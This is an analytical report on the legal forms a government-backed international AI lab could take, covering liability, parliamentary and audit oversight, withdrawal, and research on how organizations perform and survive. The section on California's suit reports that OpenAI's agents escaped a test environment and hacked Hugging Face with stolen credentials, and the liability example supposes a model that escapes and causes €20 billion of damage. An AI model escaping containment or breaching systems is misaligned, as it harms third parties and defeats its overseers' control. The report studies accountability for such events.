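Governments have already accepted liability for satellites. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if nobody was careless. The convention sets no upper limit on compensation.

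An intergovernmental organization can accept the same duties if most of its members have joined the convention. The European Space Agency has done so. A claim against such an organization works as follows:

1. The injured country presents the claim to the organization, normally through diplomatic channels and within a year.
2. If the two sides do not settle within a year, either can ask for a commission of three people to decide the amount. Its decision binds them only if they have agreed to that.
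3. The organization has six months to pay the sum they have agreed or the commission has set.
4. If it does not pay, the injured country can claim the money from the organization's members that are parties to the convention. They are jointly and severally liable, which means that the country can collect the whole sum from any one of them.

Only states can bring claims under the convention, so a victim such as a hospital would need its government's support. The convention also does not cover damage to a launching state's own citizens. It has rarely been tested. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board scattered debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid 3 million to settle the claim without admitting liability. No member of an organization has had to pay under the fourth step.

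It is still the best template for a treaty-based AI lab. The organization pays first, victims can also turn to governments that have the money to pay, and liability does not depend on carelessness, which would spare claimants a fight over how an AI model came to misbehave. An AI version should let injured people and firms claim directly.

### Companies, GIEs and Joint Undertakings

Courts make exceptions to limited liability when owners use a company for fraud, and American courts sometimes do so when the owners gave it far too little money to cover its risks. These exceptions are narrow, particularly in England. A government that guarantees the lab's loans is liable under that guarantee only to those it promised to pay.

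Governments are more likely to be held liable for their own conduct. In 1998 the US Supreme Court held that a parent company can be liable for pollution from a subsidiary's factory if the parent itself ran the operations that caused it. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue the London-based mining group Vedanta over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine, partly because Vedanta had published group-wide environmental standards and might have taken on a duty to enforce them.

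The founders of a state-shareholder company therefore have to weigh safety against liability. If governments reserve dangerous decisions for themselves, as Urenco's do, the lab is safer, but victims have a better argument that the governments made the decision that led to the damage. A government could respond that approving a training run is an act of public authority, for which foreign courts usually grant immunity. The argument for keeping control is still stronger, because being able to stop a dangerous run matters more than avoiding a few extra lawsuits.

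American courts normally treat a state-owned company as separate from the state, following a 1983 Supreme Court ruling about a Cuban bank. They ignore the separation if the state controls the company so closely that the company is merely its agent, or if respecting the separation would permit a fraud or injustice. The state's creditors can then pursue the company's assets. In 2019 a federal appeals court let a Canadian mining firm with a $1.4 billion claim against Venezuela pursue shares that belonged to the country's state oil company. A lab with several owners would be less exposed to such claims than a company controlled by one government.

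A GIE gives claimants much more protection. Under the French Commercial Code, its members answer for its debts with their own assets, and they are jointly and severally liable unless a creditor has agreed otherwise. A creditor must make a formal demand to the GIE before pursuing the members. Claimants may still recover little if the members are limited-liability companies with little capital, as Airbus's German member was.

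Under EuroHPC's founding regulation, the law that applies to a contract governs claims under it. EuroHPC must also compensate for other damage its staff cause in performing their duties, under the general principles common to the member states' laws. It pays from its own resources and is solely responsible for meeting its obligations, so a victim has no claim on the participating states merely because they are members.

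If a lab's liability rule refers to damage caused by "staff", a hospital attacked by an AI agent acting without instructions would have to trace the damage to something an employee did or failed to do, such as leaving a network connection open. EU courts usually also require a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals. The lab's founding act could instead make it liable for damage its models cause, whether or not an employee made a mistake.

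### A €20 billion claim

Suppose a lab has €4 billion in assets, and three governments hold 50%, 30% and 20% of it. One of its models escapes and causes €20 billion of damage in another country. The following figures assume that:

- the victims have proved that the lab caused all the damage and is liable for it;
- the lab has no insurance and no other creditors, and its assets sell for their full value;
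- a treaty organization waives its immunity;
- members that owe money can and do pay, and they divide the cost by their stakes.

| Form | From the lab | From its members | Victims' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organization, under the Tin Council ruling | €4 billion | Nothing | €4 billion |
| Treaty organization, under the reasoning in the Westland award | €4 billion | €16 billion | €20 billion |
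| Treaty organization with a clause like the Space Liability Convention's | €4 billion | €16 billion | €20 billion |
| Company with limited liability | €4 billion | Nothing | €4 billion |
| GIE with the three governments as direct members | €4 billion | €16 billion | €20 billion |
| Joint Undertaking under EuroHPC's rules | €4 billion | Nothing | €4 billion |

If the members must cover the missing €16 billion, their shares are €8 billion, €4.8 billion and €3.2 billion. But under joint and several liability, the victims could collect the full €16 billion from the smallest member, which would then have to recover €12.8 billion from the other two. If the largest member refused to pay anything, the other two would have to divide its share in proportion to their stakes, bringing their payments to €9.6 billion and €6.4 billion.

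Founders could instead make each government liable only for its own share. Small states would find this much easier to accept, but the victims would lose €8 billion if the largest member refused to pay. Governments are better placed than a hospital to pursue a member that refuses, so it seems fairer for them to bear that risk.

#### Changing the assumptions

A waiver of immunity matters most for the treaty organization. Without a waiver or arbitration, the victims have no legal way to collect even the €4 billion and depend on a voluntary settlement like the Tin Council's. Under every legal form, the victims must also prove the damage. If they can prove only half of it, their claim is €10 billion. Members that must cover the shortfall then owe €6 billion, divided into €3 billion, €1.8 billion and €1.2 billion, while a company with limited liability still pays its €4 billion.

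The least realistic assumption is probably that the lab's assets would sell for their full value. AI chips lose value quickly, and much of a lab's worth may lie in the model that caused the disaster.

Who benefits from insurance depends on the lab's legal form. If the lab were a company, a €2 billion insurance payout would raise the victims' total from €4 billion to €6 billion. If member governments had to cover the shortfall, victims would receive €20 billion with or without insurance, and the payout would save the governments €2 billion. Compulsory insurance is therefore more important for a company or a Joint Undertaking, but it would not be enough alone, because insurers are unlikely to cover €20 billion for a risk with so little history.

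European nuclear law combines insurance with public money. Under the Paris and Brussels conventions, as amended in 2022, the operator of a nuclear plant must cover at least €700 million of damage. The plant's home state then adds public funds to bring the total to as much as €1.2 billion, and all the member states together provide another €300 million. This €1.5 billion would pay for less than a tenth of the damage in this example, but an AI treaty could use the same layers with larger amounts.

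#### Limited liability and risk-taking

The liability rule also affects how much risk the owners are willing to take. Suppose a training run has a 1% chance of causing this accident and would otherwise bring in €100 million. If the owners can lose only the lab's €4 billion, the expected cost to them is €40 million and the run looks profitable. If they must pay for all the damage, the expected cost is €200 million and they should cancel it.

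Unlike ordinary investors, most governments would care about a disaster even if they owed nothing for it, but they would probably care less if the victims lived in another country and could not vote. That weaker concern for foreign victims is a good reason to make members liable, perhaps a better one than compensation, because a catastrophic accident might leave nobody to pay damages or claim them.

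### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts treat OpenAI as an ordinary company, so California's lawsuit against it shows what a lab without immunity can expect. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The accident happened inside a lab, before any release, so it closely resembles the escape that a multinational lab's founders should plan for.

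California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November after an investigation. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its conduct is a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that endanger the community. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up any profits from the practices in question. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

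The attorney general filed in a local court less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, without needing a new AI law or a treaty. The suit could change how the lab works even if nobody proves a large financial loss. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim for compensation.

Claims can also target a company's managers. In a separate case about harm to ChatGPT users, the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Company law protects managers from such claims much less than it protects shareholders.

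A multinational lab set up as a company would face similar suits wherever it did harm, and so would a national non-profit, which the European Future AI Lab may become. If the lab were a treaty organization with CERN's privileges, a judge would probably dismiss the case before asking whether anyone could have foreseen the attack, and the director would have immunity too. The lab's own council could still investigate and order better security, but the attack would have embarrassed the governments that sit on it.

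### Would new liability laws reach an immune lab?

Existing law leaves some victims without a good claim even against a company. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how incidents with AI agents have since revived the debate over who is responsible for harm, including harm during testing. New EU rules on defective products, which apply from 9 December 2026, make companies liable for faulty software without proof of carelessness. But only individuals can claim under these rules, so a hospital group could not. The rules also cover only products on the market, which excludes a model that escapes during a test.

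US Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasizes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the later discussion draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would help third parties such as Hugging Face. The draft is not yet law, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

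Such a clause would apply to a company owned by several governments, as long as an American court had jurisdiction over the company. Without further wording, it would probably not apply to a treaty organization with immunity, so the organization could owe compensation under the Act that no American judge could order it to pay.

In American courts, a later statute overrides an earlier treaty if Congress makes its intention clear, so Congress could state in the Act that international organizations that develop frontier models have no immunity from these claims. The United States might then be breaking its promises to the organization under international law. A lab outside the country would also have few American assets for a victim to seize.

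Conditions on market access would be less confrontational and probably more effective. Congress used them to push Intelsat into privatizing. It could likewise bar a treaty organization from selling access to its models in the United States until the organization waived immunity for damage claims and showed that it had insurance or guarantees from its members. Such conditions would not help with a lab that sold nothing in the United States.

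Lawmakers could also make the lab's commercial partners liable. A model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would make a frontier developer pay for all catastrophic harm its model causes. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and the developer could not argue in its defence that the model had acted on its own. All frontier developers in the chain would be jointly and severally liable, and would then divide the cost according to how far each had caused the harm. If an immune lab based its model on one built by an American company, victims could claim the whole sum from that company. The company would therefore have a strong reason to demand a guarantee from the lab's member governments before it handed anything over.

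## What parliaments and auditors can do under each form

If member governments have to cover a lab's debts, their parliaments will have to find the money, so legislators have good reason to want some control before the lab gets into trouble. How much control they have depends partly on the stage of membership. A parliament may be able to stop its government from joining a lab, but afterwards have only a yearly vote on funding and no say in a decision to leave.

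### Approval before a government joins

Legislatures usually have their best chance to set terms before their government ratifies a treaty, though their powers vary greatly between countries.

| Route | What the legislature does | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| United States, treaty | The Senate consents by two-thirds of the senators present | 34 senators, if all 100 vote |
| United States, statute | Both houses pass a law authorizing the agreement | A majority in either house, or usually 41 senators who refuse to end debate |
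| United Kingdom | Either house may object within 21 sitting days | A majority of the House of Commons, if it keeps objecting |
| Germany | The Bundestag and Bundesrat, the two federal chambers, pass a law approving the treaty | A majority of the Bundestag, and the Bundesrat if the law needs its consent |

For the fusion project ITER, the Energy Policy Act of 2005 required any agreement negotiated by the energy secretary to define what the United States would pay, protect it from cost overruns on components made in other countries and guarantee it access to all the data (Congressional Research Service, *ITER*, 2025). Congress then had 120 days to review the finished text (American Institute of Physics, 2006). For an AI lab, Congress could similarly demand access to safety reports and notice before any model is released. Legislators have more influence when they set such terms early than when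 they vote on a finished treaty, because changing a finished treaty requires the agreement of every other member.

Britain's Parliament has much less influence. The government lays a treaty before both houses and can ratify it after 21 sitting days unless one of them objects, according to the UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*. The government can override the House of Lords by explaining its reasons. The Commons can delay ratification indefinitely by objecting repeatedly, but the government does not have to give it time for a debate. Goldsmith (2025) writes in *Treaty scrutiny* that the Commons has never used this power. The Lords has voted against one treaty, an asylum agreement with Rwanda, in January 2024. The government ratified it anyway in April, according to the Constitution Society's *Parliamentary Scrutiny of Treaties*. Goldsmith is not neutral, because he chaired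 the Lords committee that wants stronger powers, but the voting record supports him.

British legislators have more control over immunity. A treaty does not change British law by itself, and under a 1968 law the government needs both houses of Parliament to approve an order before it can give an international organization immunity. A 1972 order of this kind blocked claims by the Tin Council's creditors. Members of Parliament could refuse to approve an order for an AI lab until its treaty waived immunity for damage claims. They can only accept or reject the order, not amend it, so they would have to demand the waiver early.

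#### Two conditions from Karlsruhe

Germany's courts can add conditions to those its legislators set. In 2012 critics asked the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe to stop the federal president from signing the laws that approved the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), a treaty organization that lends to euro countries in financial trouble. As the Federal Constitutional Court's *Applications for the issue of temporary injunctions* (2012) explains, Germany could not ratify the treaty without that signature. The court refused, but attached two conditions to ratification, which Clifford Chance's *German Federal Constitutional Court enables Germany to ratify ESM Treaty* (2012) sets out:

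- Germany's liability had to stop at its share of the ESM's capital, about €190 billion, unless the German representative agreed to more.
- The ESM's secrecy rules could not prevent the government from fully informing both chambers.

The condition on liability could complicate the rule that would be best for victims, under which an AI lab's members promise to cover all the damage it causes, without a limit. German claimants might argue that the Bundestag had given up control of the budget by accepting such a rule. That argument might fail, because Germany accepted unlimited liability for satellites under the Space Liability Convention, but a very high cap on each member's share would be safer.

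The condition on secrecy is useful to any parliament worried about a lab's inviolable archives. According to *Yes, But . . . One More Thing*, the court applied it to the inviolability of the ESM's documents and to its staff's duty of secrecy. Although the Bundestag cannot search the ESM's files, German ministers cannot use the treaty to justify withholding what they know.

The constitution also requires the government to give the Bundestag full information "at the earliest possible time" in EU matters, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Successful applications in Organstreit proceedings regarding the “ESM/Euro Plus Pact”* (2012). In June 2012 the court ruled that ministers had violated the Bundestag's right to information while negotiating the ESM. A European AI lab founded with the Commission would probably count as an EU matter, even under a separate treaty, but one shared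 with Japan and Canada might not.

#### Joining without ratification

A government that only buys shares in a lab signs no treaty, so its parliament has nothing to ratify. Parliament still approves the money, often as one line in a large budget. In the EU, the Commission must also approve the investment if it counts as state aid. It does not count as state aid if a private investor would have accepted the same terms. The Commission's review protects competitors and does not cover safety. Founders can also combine a company with a treaty, as they did for Urenco and European XFEL, which gives parliaments a treaty to ratify.

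National parliaments can influence a Joint Undertaking's founding regulation only through their minister's vote in the Council. Denmark's parliament has a committee that gives ministers a negotiating mandate beforehand, but many other parliaments only ask questions. The European Parliament gives only an opinion on the regulation.

Governments can avoid most scrutiny by keeping their agreements non-binding. According to the UK Parliament, ministers do not have to tell legislators about a memorandum of understanding, even if it contains significant financial commitments. American law requires disclosure of many such documents, but the government does not always comply. *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements* (Anderson, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the legal publication Lawfare over agreements and non-binding instruments that the department has not disclosed. On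 31 August a judge allowed most of the case to proceed. The governments behind the European Future AI Lab plan to contribute computing time. A parliament that has already paid for a national supercomputer may never get a separate vote on lending part of it to the lab.

### How Congress stopped paying for ITER

The ITER agreement came into force on 24 October 2007. Two months later Congress refused to fund the US contribution for fiscal year 2008. The Bush administration had asked for $160 million, about 15% of the total US commitment, which World Nuclear News' *US suspends financial participation in Iter* puts at $1.1 billion. Congress approved $10.7 million for related research. It also barred the Energy Department from covering the shortfall with the rest of its fusion budget, according to AIP's *Senator Alexander Warns of $750 Million ITER Default* (2008).

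The Department of Energy wrote in its own assessment of the cuts, which AIP published as *Impacts of FY 2008 Funding on DOE Office of Science Programs*, that the United States "defaults on its commitments", and it forecast up to 40 layoffs. On 10 January 2008 Under Secretary Raymond Orbach wrote to ITER's director that the United States would defer its cash payment, postpone some design and research work, and not start buying the components that took longest to make. *USDOE Reacts to ITER Funding Cuts* (2008) prints the letter in full.

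Orbach also wrote that American officials would keep taking part in the ITER Council and its committees. A member could therefore stop paying and still help run the project. CERN's rules on arrears would also allow this for a while.

Senator Lamar Alexander warned in April that breaking the agreement might cost the United States $750 million, and the agreement barred members from withdrawing during its first ten years. Even so, a supplementary spending bill that summer left out the $160 million, according to Discover's *Reprieve for Fermilab; Whither ITER?*. Negotiators from both houses did not agree on $124 million for the following year until February 2009, as *U.S. Set to Receive ITER Funding* (2009) reported. In 2023 prices, the Congressional Research Service puts the US budget for ITER at $90 million in 2007, $37 million in 2008 and $180 million in 2009. The 2008 figure is higher than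 the original vote would suggest, so the project must have received more money during the year.

Ratification therefore does not oblige a legislature to pay, at least in practice. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, recommends that an AI organization fund its core work from mandatory contributions, because donors can withdraw voluntary ones. That is sensible, but the US contribution to ITER was also mandatory. When Greece could not pay its CERN fees during its debt crisis in 2011, CERN temporarily suspended them, according to Curl, so that Greece could remain a member without having to close its own research institutes.

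ITER survived the cut because the American share was only about 9% and the reactor was years from assembly. An AI lab with three equal members would be hurt much more if one stopped paying for 14 months, because it might miss a whole generation of models. It could protect itself by keeping a cash reserve and, as in early Intelsat, letting other members take over the unpaid share.

The cut was also a poor tool of oversight. Alexander called it an "embarrassing mistake" in a complicated budget process, and Congress was not punishing ITER for bad management. Legislators who dislike one training run at an AI lab would have the same choice between funding everything and funding nothing. The earlier American departure from ITER, in 1998, had more effect on how the project was run. Congress and the administration were worried about its cost and management, and AIP reports that the other members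 restructured it significantly after the United States left.

#### Companies that need no yearly money

A profitable company can operate for decades without asking a legislature for anything, as Urenco has. A frontier lab might need new capital for every generation of chips, so it would probably have to ask its owners' parliaments for money more often.

Loans for Airbus aircraft have given British legislators a similar chance to question the company every few years. The government committed £530 million to the A380 in 2000. In 2007, after long delays to the aircraft and the sale of the last British stake in Airbus, a House of Commons committee held an inquiry and took evidence from the company and ministers. Britain's loans still gave the committee a strong reason to ask about the company. Ministers usually disclosed the size of each loan and kept the repayment terms confidential, so members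 of Parliament could see how much public money was at risk but not whether taxpayers were getting a good deal.

In a Joint Undertaking, a national parliament controls only its own country's contribution. The European Parliament has more influence because it decides the EU's annual budget together with the Council.

### Questions, secrets and audits

Once a lab is running, legislators mostly depend on what they can find out. The best evidence on companies comes from a dispute over Germany's state railway, Deutsche Bahn. In 2010, Green members of the Bundestag asked the government about its agreements with the railway, including those for a multi-billion-euro station project in Stuttgart. They considered the answers incomplete and went to court, according to DW's *Government 'must answer lawmakers' questions'*.

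In November 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled largely in their favour. The government is responsible for Deutsche Bahn's business activities, so it has to answer questions about them. It cannot refuse by citing the company's fundamental rights, because a company under complete state control has none that it can invoke against parliament.

Commercial secrecy still limits what members can learn. A Bundestag research paper explains that the state may have a financial interest in keeping its companies' information confidential, and that files may contain trade secrets of private firms, which do have fundamental rights. But according to Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz (2017), a state parliament's summary of the ruling, the government must either give understandable reasons for refusing to answer or answer in a confidential procedure. A confidential procedure would suit an AI lab, because a few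 members could read the results of a dangerous-capability test in a secure room, though they could not then tell voters what they had read.

The ruling would help much less with a multinational lab, because it covers companies in which the federal government holds a majority. If Germany owned a third of a lab, ministers would have to answer for their own decisions as shareholders but might not have to explain what the lab did. The founders could close this gap by giving every government a right to the lab's information and permission to pass it to its parliament.

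Freedom-of-information laws have a similar weakness. Britain's law covers companies that British public bodies own completely, so a lab with foreign shareholders would fall outside it. A journalist could still ask a British ministry for its own papers about the lab, but the ministry could often refuse to protect commercial interests or relations with other states. The same applies to papers from a treaty organization. A Joint Undertaking is more open because the EU's rules on public access to documents apply to it directly, with exceptions for trade secrets and security.

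#### Who can inspect the books?

| Form | Who audits the lab's accounts | What a national audit office can normally examine |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty organization | Auditors appointed by the council, often from one member's audit office | Its own government's payments and files |
| State-shareholder company | A private firm appointed by the shareholders | How its ministry manages the shares; the company's books only if the law or the statutes allow it |
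| Joint Undertaking | The European Court of Auditors reports every year | The national contribution |

A national audit office can learn a lot about a treaty organization by auditing its own government's contribution. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) pressed the Energy Department to settle its cost estimates for the American part of ITER. In 2008 the department had expected to spend at most $2.2 billion, or about $3.2 billion in 2023 prices. The Congressional Research Service now puts the cost at $6.5 billion. But GAO had no right to demand ITER's files, and it would face the same barrier at an AI lab with CERN's immunities.

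Under German budget law, a public owner with a majority stake can demand a wider audit that covers how well the managers run the company. If the federal government holds less than a majority, the responsible ministry is supposed to seek the same rights in the company's statutes where the public interest requires it. The ministry has to do this while the founders are still negotiating, because a company has little reason to agree to more auditing once it is established.

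The European Court of Auditors has direct access to a Joint Undertaking, and its report on EuroHPC's recruitment shows that it can find problems a lab's supporters play down. The European Parliament uses the Court's yearly reports when it votes on discharge, its formal approval of how a body has spent its money. But if a Joint Undertaking wasted money on a training run in January 2028, Parliament would not normally vote on that year's accounts until spring 2030. A refusal would embarrass the director without stopping any work. Parliament has refused discharge to the Council of the EU for well over a decade, and the Council has carried on as before.

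None of these auditors would normally check whether a model could escape. Under any of the legal forms, a parliament that wants independent evidence on safety needs a separate inspector with technical staff.

### Leaving without a vote

Without asking Congress, President Trump directed US agencies on 7 January 2026 to withdraw from 66 international bodies as soon as possible. The memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), lists 31 UN bodies and 35 others.

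The United States left fewer than 66 treaties. *Signed with Advice and Consent, Withdrawn Without*, in the Fordham International Law Journal, points out that most of the 66 items on the withdrawal list were not organizations, conventions or treaties. The list includes the UN's International Law Commission, whose members are individual experts rather than states. For UN bodies, the memorandum defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. ITER is not on the list.

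The UN climate convention is much better evidence, because the Senate had approved it in 1992 without opposition. According to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, the mainstream legal view is that a president can withdraw from such a treaty unilaterally if international law permits it and neither the Senate's consent nor a statute restricts it. The Supreme Court declined to settle the question in 1979, when President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan. The former State Department lawyer Harold Koh disputes the mainstream view in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, arguing that leaving should need the same kind of legislative approval as joining. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, find this argument compelling but note that no court has adopted it.

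A treaty's notice period may delay a president's withdrawal more than Congress does. The climate convention requires a year's notice, and the US exit is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). A lab's founders could require departing members to give longer notice and to keep paying for computing contracts that members have already approved.

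Congress could write limits on withdrawal into the law that authorizes American membership, but a president might not respect them. In 2019 Congress required notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty on military observation flights. The Justice Department responded that this interfered with the president's exclusive authority, according to Nevitt and Patel. British ministers can also leave many treaties without a vote in Parliament, although the Constitution Society notes that they need Parliament's cooperation if leaving changes domestic law.

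Legislators can have more say over the sale of shares. German budget law requires both chambers to consent before the federal government sells a stake of special importance, unless the budget already provides for the sale or compelling reasons justify an exception. A German government could therefore find it harder to sell its part of an AI company than to leave a treaty organization. But this protection depends on each country's law and covers only the sale of shares, so a minister could stop attending meetings or refuse new capital without anyone's consent.

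### Do companies escape democratic control?

Critics of the company form argue that governments use it to avoid parliamentary scrutiny, citing directors' duties and commercial secrecy. Its defenders reply that a minister who holds the state's shares has to answer for them at home, whereas a government that loses a vote in an international council can blame the other members.

The Deutsche Bahn ruling supports the defenders, but only for a company with one dominant public owner. Suppose a lab with three equal shareholders releases a model that many Dutch legislators consider dangerous. The Dutch minister can say that the board decided, that the Dutch nominee owed a duty to the company and that the discussion was confidential. If the lab had a council like CERN's, the minister could say that the Netherlands voted against the release and lost. The Dutch parliament gets little satisfaction either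 way, but with a council it at least learns how its government voted. In a Joint Undertaking like EuroHPC, the minister could also point to the Commission, which has half the votes.

A minister has no such excuse if the release needed every government's consent. Under a committee like Urenco's, any government could have refused, so each parliament can ask its minister why they agreed. National vetoes therefore improve accountability more than the choice between a company and a treaty organization does. They also slow decisions, so founders should reserve them for the most dangerous steps. For everything else, publishing the votes would at least stop ministers from misrepresenting how they voted.

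A company gives the parliament of its host country more power to question its director than the other member countries' parliaments have, an inequality that a treaty organization mostly avoids. If a lab registers in Paris, a French parliamentary inquiry can summon its director and compel answers under French law. The Finnish and Polish parliaments can only invite the director, even if their countries paid as much as France. The director of a treaty organization can usually decline to appear before any of them.

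The members' parliaments could question the director jointly about an accident, which would take less time than seven separate hearings. The EU already does this with its police agency, Europol. Since 2017, members of national parliaments and the European Parliament have met in a joint group that questions Europol's leaders and can ask for documents. An AI lab's founding act could create a similar group under any legal form, with security clearance for a few of its members and a right to see incident reports at the same time as the governments.

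## Comparative studies of speed, survival and performance

CERN, Airbus and EuroHPC have all done useful work under different legal forms, so a few well-chosen examples could support almost any choice. Studies of many organizations leave less room for selective examples, but they don't compare treaty organizations, state-owned companies and hybrids doing the same task. Most look at differences within one form, and none includes a frontier AI lab.

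### Independence on paper and in practice

The best evidence on performance comes from Lall's *Beyond Institutional Design*, which covers 53 international organizations. Forty-six are intergovernmental (such as the World Food Programme), five are public-private partnerships, two are non-governmental, and none is a company. More than three-quarters work in economic development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or public health.

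Lall measured performance with ratings that five donor governments published between 2008 and 2013. Most of these ratings cover whether an organization achieves its goals, controls its costs and responds to the people it serves. The governments could have favoured organizations that served their own interests, but their ratings agreed fairly well with one another and with surveys that included developing countries.

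Lall then scored each organization's independence from its member states on a six-part index:

- three parts on whether the staff propose policies, draft the budget and set the governing bodies' agenda;
- one part on whether those bodies decide by majority or need unanimity;
- two parts on money from donors other than states and on income the organization earns itself.

Each organization got one score for its formal rules and another for what happened in practice, based on a survey of the organizations' heads and on financial accounts. The two scores correlated at only 0.35.

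An extra point of independence in practice was associated with a performance rating about 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. An extra point of formal independence was associated with a rating only 0.02 higher, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the same control variables, the model using independence in practice explained 22% of the variation in ratings, compared with 3% for the model using formal independence.

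Under the constitution of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the director-general drafts the programme and budget, and members can decide most matters by majority. In practice, committees of state delegates propose the main policies, and members almost always decide by consensus. The FAO had one of the lowest ratings and the World Food Programme one of the highest, although the two bodies have similar memberships, similar governing boards and about 4,000 staff each.

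Success might also lead governments to give an organization more freedom, rather than freedom leading to success. Lall tested for this with a statistical method that uses the technical difficulty of an organization's work to predict its independence. The results held, but the method assumes that technical difficulty does not affect performance directly, which nobody can verify. Lall makes the same argument with a larger dataset in a later book.

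This finding is a reason for an AI lab not to rely on a well-drafted statute. CERN's convention forbids governments from instructing its staff, but a new lab could copy that clause and still end up like the FAO. The study is much less useful for choosing between a treaty organization and a company, because it compares the rules of organizations that mostly share one legal form.

Founders may also need to worry about too much independence. Organizations whose staff did their own research scored about 0.7 points higher on independence in practice, and Lall argues that specialist knowledge protects staff from interference. An AI lab's researchers would know far more about its models than any government delegate, so they might gain a lot of freedom regardless of the founding documents. That freedom could improve the research but make it harder for governments to notice a dangerous training run.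 The donors' ratings did not cover that kind of risk.

### How often treaty organizations die

Treaty organizations end more often than many people assume. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) found that 218 of 561 intergovernmental organizations created by states between 1815 and 2005, or 39%, no longer existed by 2015. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them had ended within two decades.

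Death did not always mean failure, as the table shows.

| How the organization ended | Number |
|---|---|
| A successor replaced it | 61 |
| Its members dissolved it | 58 |
| It became inactive | 48 |
| It merged with another organization or joined one | 40 |
| Its treaty expired | 4 |
| Unknown or unclassified | 7 |

The first two European space organizations count as dead because they merged to form the European Space Agency in 1975. Excluding successions and mergers lowers the share of organizations that died from 39% to about 21%. The lower figure is more relevant to a government deciding whether to invest in a lab, since a successor can take over the computers and staff.

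At any given age, technical and scientific organizations had about a 40% lower risk of ending than economic organizations, and a more than 50% lower risk if successions and mergers are not counted as endings. Of 19 technical bodies that existed when the First World War began, two ended during the war or its aftermath, compared with six of ten economic ones. Most of the long-term survivors did work such as standardizing postal rates or weights and measures, which Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes as having great practical value but limited geopolitical consequences. Frontier AI has very large geopolitical consequences, so an AI lab might be more like the security organizations, which had the highest risk of ending without a successor.

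Having more members also seemed to help organizations survive. Each additional member was associated with about a 3% lower risk of death, but successful organizations attract members, so some of this difference is probably an effect of success. European organizations were about seven times as likely to die as global ones. This difference was no longer statistically significant once successions and mergers counted as survival, which makes it less of a concern for a European lab.

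Outside events strongly affected whether organizations survived. Deaths peaked around the two world wars and rose again in the 1990s, and the follow-up study *What Kills International Organizations?* also identifies external shocks as a leading cause. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that a single exit can have no effect on an organization's lifespan, but several exits raise the risk of death. When the dominant country in a region leaves, the remaining members sometimes respond with reforms, much as ITER's members did after the United States left in 1998.

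These numbers cannot show whether a company would have lasted longer, because the dataset contains no companies. It also leaves out voting rules and budgets, which are hard to compare across two centuries. The dataset probably undercounts failures too. It omits projects whose founders never agreed on a treaty, and an organization that does almost nothing can count as alive until it has been inactive for ten years.

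### State ownership and shared ownership

Research on companies mostly compares state ownership with private ownership. *From State to Market* (2001), a widely cited survey of privatization studies by William Megginson and Jeffry Netter, concludes that private companies are more efficient and profitable than comparable state-owned ones. It combines three studies that compared the finances of about 200 companies before and after privatization. Average profit rose from about 9% of sales to about 13%.

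Some of that gain may have other causes, because governments often sell their most promising companies first and open markets to competition at the same time. Profit is also a poor measure of a publicly funded lab. A lab could raise its profits by releasing models sooner or spending less on security, when many of its founders would want the opposite.

Partial state ownership is closer to what a multinational lab would have. Anthony Boardman and Aidan Vining's 1989 study of the 500 largest industrial companies outside the United States found that companies with mixed public and private ownership performed no better than fully state-owned ones. Airbus shows that mixed ownership can work, but it is a single company that people remember because it succeeded.

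The size of each owner's stake also matters. Charles Dhanaraj and Paul Beamish (2004) followed almost 13,000 foreign subsidiaries of Japanese companies, including many joint ventures. Subsidiaries were least likely to survive when the Japanese parent held less than 20%, and those more than 80% owned by the parent survived about as well as wholly owned ones. A small stake probably gives an owner less reason to rescue a venture in trouble. A lab with many small government shareholders might therefore need minimum membership periods like CERN's. The comparison is loose, though, because governments have diplomatic reasons to stay that companies lack.

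### How long each form takes to set up

Supporters of companies and Joint Undertakings often say that treaties are too slow. The table shows the time from the first formal proposal for each organization to its legal creation. For ITER, the count starts at the opening of official negotiations, the nearest equivalent to a formal proposal. Two rows cover the Square Kilometre Array (SKA), a giant radio telescope in Australia and South Africa, which was run first by a British company and later by a treaty organization.

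| Organization | Legal form | Start | Legal existence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Treaty organization | June 1950, UNESCO resolution on regional laboratories | September 1954 | 4 years 3 months |
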